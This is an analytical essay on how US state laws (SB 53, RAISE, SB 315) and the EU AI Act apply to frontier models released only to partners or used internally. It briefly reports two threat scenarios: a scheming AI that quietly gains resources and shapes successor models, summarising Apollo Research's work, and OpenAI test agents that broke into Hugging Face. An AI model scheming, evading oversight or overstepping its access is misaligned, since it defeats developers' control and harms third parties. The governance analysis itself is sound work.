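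The third gap is regulators' lack of information, where partner access and internal use differ most. With internal use, a regulator may have to show that the law covers a system before it can demand facts about the system's computing power, capabilities and uses, yet it may need those facts to show that the law applies. Outsiders know about one such system, which Anthropic calls Model 2, because Anthropic chose to describe it. Partners can at least report faults, but they are a weak substitute for the public because the developer selects them and they may fear losing access if they complain.

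Voluntary assessments fill only part of this gap. Companies in METR's study could withdraw silently before they approved the release of any private information, and they could redact that information. METR also writes that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of its decisions, including which redactions to contest.

### Apollo Research's case for governing internal use

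Researchers were worried about internal use before the current partner-only releases began. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the fact that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so automating their work is among the most valuable uses for such a system. A company that is ahead can use its system to extend its lead, which gives it a reason to release and reveal less. Stix and colleagues expected that some systems might only ever be used internally.

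Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly automate its research with a scheming system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could then gain resources and shape later models without anyone noticing. The second is that the system might do what the company wants, and the company might gain power so quickly and quietly that it threatens democratic institutions. Stix and colleagues note that other industries, such as those handling dangerous biological agents and new chemicals, have rules on internal access and use, and they recommend that AI companies extend their safety policies to cover these too.

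Model 2 fits their prediction fairly well. It is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), and Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. As of August, Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) also reports that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. This looks more like ordinary development than a decision to hoard the best model, though an outsider would struggle to tell the two apart.

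METR's findings give the loss-of-control scenario some support. The scenario about democratic institutions is more speculative, partly because very little information about internal use is public, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do the benefits to defenders outweigh the costs?

Defenders kept their head start when Fable 5 came out, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, because Fable 5's classifiers still held the public to roughly the level of Opus 4.8 for cyber work. The head start lasts until attackers find a reliable way past the classifiers or another developer releases a comparable model without them. One practitioner, writing on rud.is, thinks such a model is already out, calling the freely available GLM 5.3 equally capable. If that opinion is right, restricting Mythos 5 now protects very little.

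The loss of public scrutiny is harder to measure. Anthropic learns about strange behaviour partly from users' ratings, emails and social media posts. It also relies on experience with earlier models, whose heavy use would probably have produced warning signs if they had been pursuing harmful goals. A model with a couple of hundred customer organisations generates much less of this evidence, especially about failures that occur only in unusual situations. Restricting access limits the harm a badly behaved model can do, but it also makes people less likely to discover the bad behaviour.

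Concentration of advantage seems a smaller problem when partners use a model than when its developer uses it internally. Glasswing partners include some of the world's largest technology companies, but Anthropic limited them to defensive work. Anthropic can use its own models for almost anything, including building better ones.

For a model this good at writing exploits, giving defenders early access probably does reduce total harm for a few months. It keeps out a very large number of possible attackers, and the remaining risks come from a much smaller group whom the developer or a cloud company can watch. The case for restricting access weakens as other developers catch up, but the loss of scrutiny lasts as long as the restriction. This case also does little to justify lightly monitored internal use, because a model that stays inside its developer gives outside defenders no head start.

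## Do the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover partner-only release?

The laws of all three states cover partner-only release. California's release duties begin when a developer gives a frontier model to outside users for real work, however few they are. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, Illinois's starts in stages from about the same date, and both define release in almost the same way as California's. But the laws mostly require a developer that releases a model to partners to provide information. None of them requires a state official to approve the release or sets rules for choosing or monitoring partners.

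### Which developers and releases California covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Many of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI are well above that figure, and their newest models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold.

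Partners have no duties under SB 53 for a model that someone else trained. Google is a frontier developer and a Glasswing partner, but its duties cover its own models, not Mythos Preview. A cloud company that hosts partners' access also has no duties for a model it didn't train, even if it keeps all the logs.

A developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and applies whether or not the third party pays for access or receives the weights, so a model is deployed even if only one company uses it through an API.

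The exception covers access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. For example, a developer hasn't deployed a model when the AI Security Institute tests it before launch. But the exception doesn't cover a Glasswing partner that uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own browser, because the partner is evaluating the browser rather than the model.

Cloud hosting probably counts as deployment. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to a third party when it supplied the model for AWS to run on Bedrock, and it did so to serve customers. Deployment may therefore have begun slightly before the first Bedrock customer sent a prompt.

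Some groups of users are harder to classify. The contractors who worked without Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were rating and testing models, so Anthropic probably wasn't deploying the models to them. But they worked for outside vendors, so their access wasn't clearly internal use either. SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" or "third party". A company as large as Google could probably give a model to tens of thousands of staff in its subsidiaries without deploying it, while a start-up that shared its model with a single customer would have deployed it.

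### Applying the definition to real releases

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, generally applicable restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

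The report must be public even if only a dozen companies can use the model. It does not have to name those companies or say how many there are.

Anthropic had to publish a report on Mythos Preview by 7 April at the latest, and it published its system card with the announcement. The report may have been due earlier, since many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If they were mainly searching their own code for flaws, Anthropic had already deployed the model and the report was weeks late, but early access mainly for evaluating the model would not count as deployment. A pilot usually involves some of both, and SB 53 has no test for deciding which purpose is primary. It is also unclear whether the developer's purpose or the partner's matters more.

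GPT-5.6 is a simpler case. OpenAI deployed it on 26 June by giving about 20 companies access, so the report was due then, not at the public launch on 9 July. OpenAI could have argued that the companies were testing the model, but that argument could cover almost any early customer. The government's own testing, by contrast, probably falls within the exception. The public launch didn't require another report unless OpenAI had substantially modified the model in the meantime.

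SB 53 is least clear about versions with reduced safeguards, because it doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer sets its own test for when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and must explain that test in its framework.

The act's rules for counting computing power suggest what might qualify as a modified version. They include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among a developer's material modifications, and both change the weights. By that standard, there is a decent case that GPT-5.4-Cyber is a modified version, since OpenAI trained it further to refuse less. The case is weaker for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, although lifting them makes a large difference to what users can do.

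Mythos 5 also arguably counts as modified. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which may be broad enough to include the filters around the weights. If so, removing the filters changes the model. This reading seems closer to the purpose of a report on catastrophic risk, but a developer could reasonably reject it.

The answer made little practical difference in June, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day and one report could cover both. It would matter much more if a developer lifted a model's safeguards for partners months after the public launch.

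Even then, the developer would probably have to review the risks, though it might not have to publish the result. Its framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model, and giving partners an unfiltered version looks like such a decision. This requirement isn't limited to new or substantially modified models.

### What a developer owes for internal use

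Some of SB 53's duties apply before any outsider has the model. A large developer must publish a framework, and as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, explains, the framework has to cover models that only employees use. It must describe how the company:

- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company
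- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

For Mythos Preview, this produces the following timeline.

| Period in 2026 | What happened | What Anthropic owed under SB 53 |
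|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | Anthropic trained the model | A published framework, including security for unreleased weights |
| From 24 February | Staff used an early version | A review before extensive internal use, as its framework describes, and a summary of any internal-risk assessment in its next submission to the state |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Some partners used the model | A transparency report, unless the primary purpose was developing or evaluating the model |
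| 7 April | Anthropic announced the partner release | A transparency report, at the latest |

The second row depends on the word "extensively", which is undefined. It could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the share of the company's work it does, or how much it can do unsupervised. Use can be extensive by one of these measures but not by another. A model that runs training jobs overnight for one small team may be more dangerous than one that a thousand employees use to summarise documents.

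Anthropic held its 24-hour alignment review before it gave staff wide access, which suggests that it judged the extent of use by the number of users. SB 53 calls for roughly this kind of review, although Anthropic's concerned the model's behaviour and the act also covers help with weapons. A company that read the act more loosely could let a few teams use a model for months before deciding that its use had become extensive.

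The quarterly summaries are also slow compared with the pace of these releases. Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its first internal use. On a fixed three-month cycle, there is a slightly less than even chance that a deadline would fall within those six weeks, so the state could easily have learned about the model from the press. The duty is also to summarise "any assessment", so a developer that has not yet assessed a model has nothing to send, although it may be breaking its own framework.

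The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. A developer that never releases a model, as Anthropic plans with Model 2, never has to publish a transparency report on it, and the public may learn nothing through SB 53 beyond the general framework.

The duties that cover internal use continue once partners have access, so Anthropic has to manage the risks from its own staff's use of Mythos Preview as well as the risks from the partner release.

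### The developer's own framework as the standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which makes formerly voluntary commitments legally binding. But it sets no minimum standard for the commitments in that framework, so a company with a detailed and demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework.

There has already been a dispute about what a framework means. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that GPT-5.3-Codex triggered the high-risk threshold in OpenAI's framework and that OpenAI then denied that the framework required what it appeared to require. The article is from an anonymous website and is weak evidence that OpenAI did anything wrong, but future cases may well involve similar arguments over the meaning of a framework the company itself wrote.

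A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen a rule, give partners a model under the looser rule, and publish the change afterwards.

Frameworks can still affect what companies do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that after Astra reached a critical safety threshold, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until the company had stronger security controls. If a company's framework requires such a pause, continuing the work violates SB 53, even if no one outside the company can use the model.

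#### Risks outside the definition

The act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview. It covers foreseeable and material risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
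- carried out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic mainly feared that people would use the model to attack software. This definition seems to exclude attacks in which a hacker directs the model step by step, however much damage follows, but it may cover attacks in which a hacker starts an agent and leaves it to work alone. Developers publish a lot about human-directed hacking, but SB 53 probably doesn't require most of it.

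#### No licence and no ban

A developer needs no licence to train a frontier model in California or to give it to partners. It may release a model it considers dangerous if its framework allows the release and its public statements are honest. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Unless its framework under SB 53 was stricter than that policy, Anthropic could legally have sold the model to everyone.

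California considered stronger rules. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed SB 53 as a narrower replacement. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now calls this a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The same analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that included annual outside audits, but the final text omits them.

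The argument for the lighter approach is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. This is a good reason to leave out technical standards, which could be out of date within a year, but a weaker reason to leave basic terms like "extensively" undefined, since a legislature could define them without predicting how the technology will change.

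#### Redactions, whistleblowers and penalties

Under SB 53, a developer may redact what is necessary from its published framework or transparency report to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. For a model that is good at hacking, public safety could justify extensive redactions, such as details of unpatched flaws. SB 53 does not assign anyone to compare the redacted and full versions.

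Employees are therefore an important source of information. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

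But SB 53 counts someone as a covered employee only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who notices a problem while using the model for ordinary coding may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The same is probably true of an employee at a partner company, because SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers, which most partners aren't.

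Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Violations include missing or inadequate documents, false or misleading statements about risk, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. A fine of this size won't deter a large developer by itself, but a public finding that the developer broke its own safety rules could do more damage.

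SB 53's penalty section applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and gives it to partners must still publish a basic transparency report, but the law provides no civil penalty if it doesn't.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became much more like California's SB 53 when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois then became the third state with a law of this kind. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the outside audit one of the law's most distinctive features. All three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

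| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Access that does not count as deployment | Primarily for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Primarily for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Public report on deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
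| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

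#### New York

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A partner-only release can easily meet this condition. For example, a San Francisco developer that gives a new model to a bank such as JPMorganChase for use in the bank's New York offices would have deployed it there, even if no other customer in the state had access.

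From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of oversight. Because the rule covers developing and operating a model, it can apply to purely internal use. It also applies to models that partners already have. The developer won't need a new transparency report for an unchanged model from 2026, but it will need a current disclosure statement if the model still operates in the state.

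This is much closer to registration than to a licence. The statement lists the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. It doesn't describe any model, and the act gives officials no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. The fine for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

New York's more important addition may be rulemaking power. A new office within the Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could define "extensively", specify when lifting safeguards amounts to a substantial modification, or require developers to send it their frameworks. New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk topic, which would give the office some basis for objecting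 to vague ones.

New York's final text does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office will therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

#### Illinois

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315, access primarily for "researching" the model doesn't count as deployment. This gives academics who study a model's behaviour a clearer exemption. The exemption shouldn't cover biologists who use a model to study viruses, because they are researching viruses, not the model. Still, a developer that gives scientists a version without biology safeguards might try to argue that it does, an argument that would be harder to make in California or New York.

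MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that most of the bill would take effect in 2027, with the audits delayed until 2028 to give auditors time to build expertise. The enacted text also delays the duty to have a framework until 2028. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require. This shouldn't matter much in practice, because California already requires a framework.

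From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

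The audit is the strongest check in any of the three laws on the problems described above. An auditor could find out when and why partners first used a model, whether a review came before extensive internal use, and how the company decided that a version with reduced safeguards needed no separate report. Developers currently make these judgements without routine outside review.

But the auditor checks compliance rather than safety, so if a framework sets a weak standard and the company meets it, the auditor should report that it complied. Audits are also annual, while Anthropic released four Mythos models to partners between April and November 2026. The findings will usually come too late to affect a particular release, though they may influence the next one.

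### Enforcement, unclear terms and federal pre-emption

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should carry out SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as an exchange in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. They want California to develop better ways of evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider the possibility of AI fully automating AI research a new challenge, and such automation would probably begin with internal use.

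More than a year after Newsom signed the law, *Trust but Verify* still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies such rules should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. Its contributors know the subject unusually well, but several have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

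Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is more critical of how compliance is checked. The advocacy group argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text largely supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. *Trust but Verify* is more persuasive about what the law could become than about what it does now.

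California's agencies also have little power to settle the unclear terms. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this duty doesn't cover "deploy", "extensively" or "substantially modified". Developers will decide what those terms mean until the attorney general challenges them in court, the legislature amends the act, or New York writes a rule that companies find easier to follow everywhere.

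No company seems to have been publicly penalized under SB 53 so far. The best-known test of the law involved internal use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, although California sued OpenAI over it in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill that would slow AI development and impose "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

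Federal law could override all three state laws. President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as part of a continuing debate about who should govern the technology. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, which normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

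SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. The partners in a partner-only release sometimes include government agencies. If such a contract required secrecy about a model, the developer might not have to publish everything that SB 53 would otherwise require.

The states have also prepared for federal rules that do not pre-empt their laws. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois would accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits at least as strict as its own.

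## Does the EU AI Act apply to models that are never released to the public?

The EU's AI Act most likely covers a frontier model as soon as its developer supplies it to one customer in the EU, even if the public never gets access. The act is less likely to cover a model that no EU customer can use, even when its output ends up in Europe. Unlike California's SB 53, the act doesn't clearly state whether it covers models that only the developer's own staff use, so lawyers disagree about them.

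The EU AI Act's main duties for frontier developers apply to models, while its rules on high-risk uses, such as border control, apply to systems. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, a security agent built on the model Claude Mythos Preview is a system.

### When is a model on the EU market?

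A developer's duties for a general-purpose model depend on whether it has placed the model on the market. Article 3 of the act defines this term and two related ones, which Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, examines in detail:

- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)): making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time.
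- Making available on the market (Article 3(10)): supplying a model or system "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
- Putting into service (Article 3(11)): supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose.

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system, whereas under California law the developer deploys a model by releasing it. The EU act says a developer can put a system into service, but it has no equivalent term for doing this with a model.

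None of these definitions sets a minimum number of customers or requires an offer to the public. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, supports this reading. In the passages Pistillo quotes, commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context, and supplying a product counts as making it available only if it is intended for end use on the EU market. A contract that lets one company in the EU use a model in its business seems to meet both conditions. It makes no difference if the developer pays for the usage, as Anthropic did with credits for Glasswing partners.

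The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models even include some internal uses among their examples of placing a model on the market, so the Commission doesn't think "the market" means the general public.

### A partner in the EU

If a bank in Frankfurt uses Mythos Preview through an API to look for flaws in its own software, Anthropic has supplied the model for use in the EU in a business context and has placed it on the market, even if every other partner is American.

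An American partner with European offices raises a similar issue. If Anthropic let a US company's engineers in Ireland use the model, it would be used in the EU even if the contract were American. Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how authorities will interpret "on the Union market", so a developer might argue that it had supplied the model only to the American parent company. That argument seems weak if the developer knew where the engineers worked.

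Supplying a model through a cloud company could bring forward the date it is placed on the market. The definition covers supply for distribution as well as for use, so a developer may have placed a model on the market once it gives the model to a cloud company to offer to EU customers, before any of them uses it.

A developer's best defence is probably that a limited preview still counts as testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The law firm CMS suggests in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption if it needed to. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably wasn't that kind of testing.

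This seems too generous to Anthropic. Glasswing partners were using the model to find flaws in software that banks and cloud platforms depend on. That was either ordinary use, which the exemption doesn't cover, or testing in real-world conditions, which it excludes. The exemption would more plausibly cover a short pilot in which a partner mainly reports back on the model's performance.

Reduced-safeguard versions of public models are easier to classify. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, so once Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, that model is on the market. Anthropic could still dispute which obligations apply to Mythos 5, the partners' version, but it could hardly claim that the act doesn't cover the underlying model.

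### A model closed to EU customers

A developer might instead restrict a model to partners in the United States and block access from Europe. Article 2(1)(c) extends the act to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". An American partner might use Mythos Preview to write an operating system patch that millions of Europeans then install. The patch is arguably output used in the EU, and both the partner and Anthropic would have expected Europeans to use it.

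Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, explains that legislators partly wanted to stop companies from sending EU data abroad, processing it there and bringing the results back. The act's wording is much broader, so a single AI-generated post made in the US and shared on social media in the EU might bring the system's provider under the act.

The Commission has tried to limit this in its guidelines on the act's transparency rules, which state that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not be enough by itself to trigger those duties. Under that approach, a criminal who used a stolen login to attack a Spanish hospital probably wouldn't bring the developer within the act, although CMS considers the point unclear. The operating-system repair is more likely to do so, because it is authorised and foreseeable.

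But even a broad reading of Article 2(1)(c) would make little difference to a frontier developer, because it refers to AI systems and the heaviest duties fall on providers of models. A broad reading might bring Anthropic's hosted service under the rules for systems. However, according to the European Commission, the act imposes no obligations on systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories. A tool that finds software flaws will often fall outside all three.

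A developer that actually keeps a model out of the EU can therefore probably avoid the main duties, even if the model changes software that Europeans rely on. This gives developers a reason to exclude European partners. European defenders would then lose the head start, while attackers with a stolen login could still use the model against them.

### A model used only inside its developer

Pistillo finds four ways in which the act might cover internal systems:

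- Own use, under Article 2(1)(a): a developer that gives staff in an EU office an internal coding agent has arguably put a system into service, because the definition includes "own use in the Union".
- Business use, also under Article 2(1)(a): commercial activity need not involve a sale, so a developer might place a system on the market by making it available to its own business.
- Deployers in the EU, under Article 2(1)(b): the act covers anyone based in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, and doesn't exclude the developer's staff.
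- Output in the EU, under Article 2(1)(c): a developer might run a research agent in California and send the results to staff in Europe, who use them in their work.

The first argument is the most convincing because it relies on the act's own wording. Pistillo doubts the second because it stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and removes most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". All but the output argument require the system or its users to be in the EU. A developer whose internal model is used only by its staff in San Francisco may not be covered under any of the four arguments.

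#### From systems to models

These arguments concern systems, so Pistillo needs another argument to show that the duties for models apply. That argument comes from Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's articles.

A developer's staff usually connect its model to company data, tools and permissions, which makes the model part of a system. The developer arguably puts this system into service when it gives it to staff in the EU for its intended purpose. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The Act's duties for models would then apply even if no customer has ever used the model.

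Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be strange, because the act would then cover an internal system built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

The biggest problem for this argument is that Recital 97 also says the model duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, but it is the act's most direct statement about internal use. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the Commission's guidelines similarly count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of individuals there.

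A model that only summarises a company's meetings is probably outside the act, but there is a reasonable case for covering one that writes much of the code for a commercial product or produces training data for the next model. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 does both.

Whether the Act covers Model 2 depends on the meaning of "essential". If it means that the company could not offer the product without the model, Model 2 is probably exempt, because Anthropic could do the same work more slowly with older models. If it means that the product customers receive depends on the model's work, Model 2 may well be covered. The broader meaning fits the purpose of the safety rules better, since mistakes or sabotage in that work could reach customers, but a developer could reasonably argue for the narrower one.

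A recital can also help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a broad reading of Recital 109 that might otherwise widen the research exemption. But a developer could use the same principle against Pistillo, since Article 2(1)(a) applies the act to general-purpose models only when someone places them on the market.

#### The research exemptions

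Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, even for companies that use AI to do AI research, because a general-purpose model that also writes product code or answers staff questions has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

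The act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which distinguishes them by scale and purpose. Scientific research under REACH takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing products and scaling up their production.

Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, as would training a model to learn how its internal computations work. Improving the training process for a company's next commercial model would be product-oriented and would not qualify.

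Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some scientific research is enormous, such as that at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. Purpose is also hard to establish when a discovery made for its own sake becomes part of the next product. Still, it would be hard to describe a frontier company's main internal model as having only a scientific purpose.

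Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model reaches the market. Pistillo reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. On this reading, training and testing a coding agent would be exempt, but the exemption would end once staff began to use the agent for real work.

This reading is plausible for systems, since Article 2(8) refers to putting into service as well as placing on the market. But it assumes that internal use can put a system into service, which is the point in dispute. The reading faces a further obstacle for models, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that spends a year using a model to develop its successor could argue that the exclusion covers the whole year.

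Pistillo makes a good case that the act covers some internal systems in the EU. The case for applying the model duties to all internal use is weaker. Those duties most plausibly apply to a model that staff in the EU use and that a commercial product depends on.

### What the developer of a covered model must do

The act's heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could contribute to large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists help with biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks as examples. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. CMS sees little realistic doubt that Mythos Preview qualifies.

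Slaughter and May points out that a specialised model can escape these rules, because the act classes only general-purpose models as having systemic risk. A developer could in principle train a model that does little except find security flaws, give it to partners in the EU, and have none of the systemic-risk duties. OpenAI's cyber versions are different because they are variants of general-purpose models.

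Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attack.

These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice gives the details. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. A signatory must adopt a safety framework that explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must also send a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules.

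In its Model Report, the developer must describe the versions of a model that it makes available or uses, including differences in their risks and safeguards. A report on Fable 5 should therefore explain how these differ when partners get Mythos 5. California's law is less clear on this point.

The developer must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The AI Office can learn about internal use from a report on a model that customers already have, but a model that never reaches the market may not have its own report.

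#### Which duties wait for market placement?

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that providers' duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run and ends when the provider retires the model. Pistillo separates the question of when the duties begin for a covered model from the question of whether the act covers the model at all. The Commission's statement combines the two, so it sounds as though every large model is covered from its first day of training. If the developer places a model on the market, the duties apply as follows.

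| Duty | Source | Does it wait for market placement? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Article 55 | No, it begins during development |
| Protect the model from theft and attack | Article 55 | No |
| Continue developing or using the model only if its systemic risks are acceptable | Code | No |
| Adopt a safety framework | Code | Due before placement |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Code | Due before placement (two weeks before, according to CMS) |
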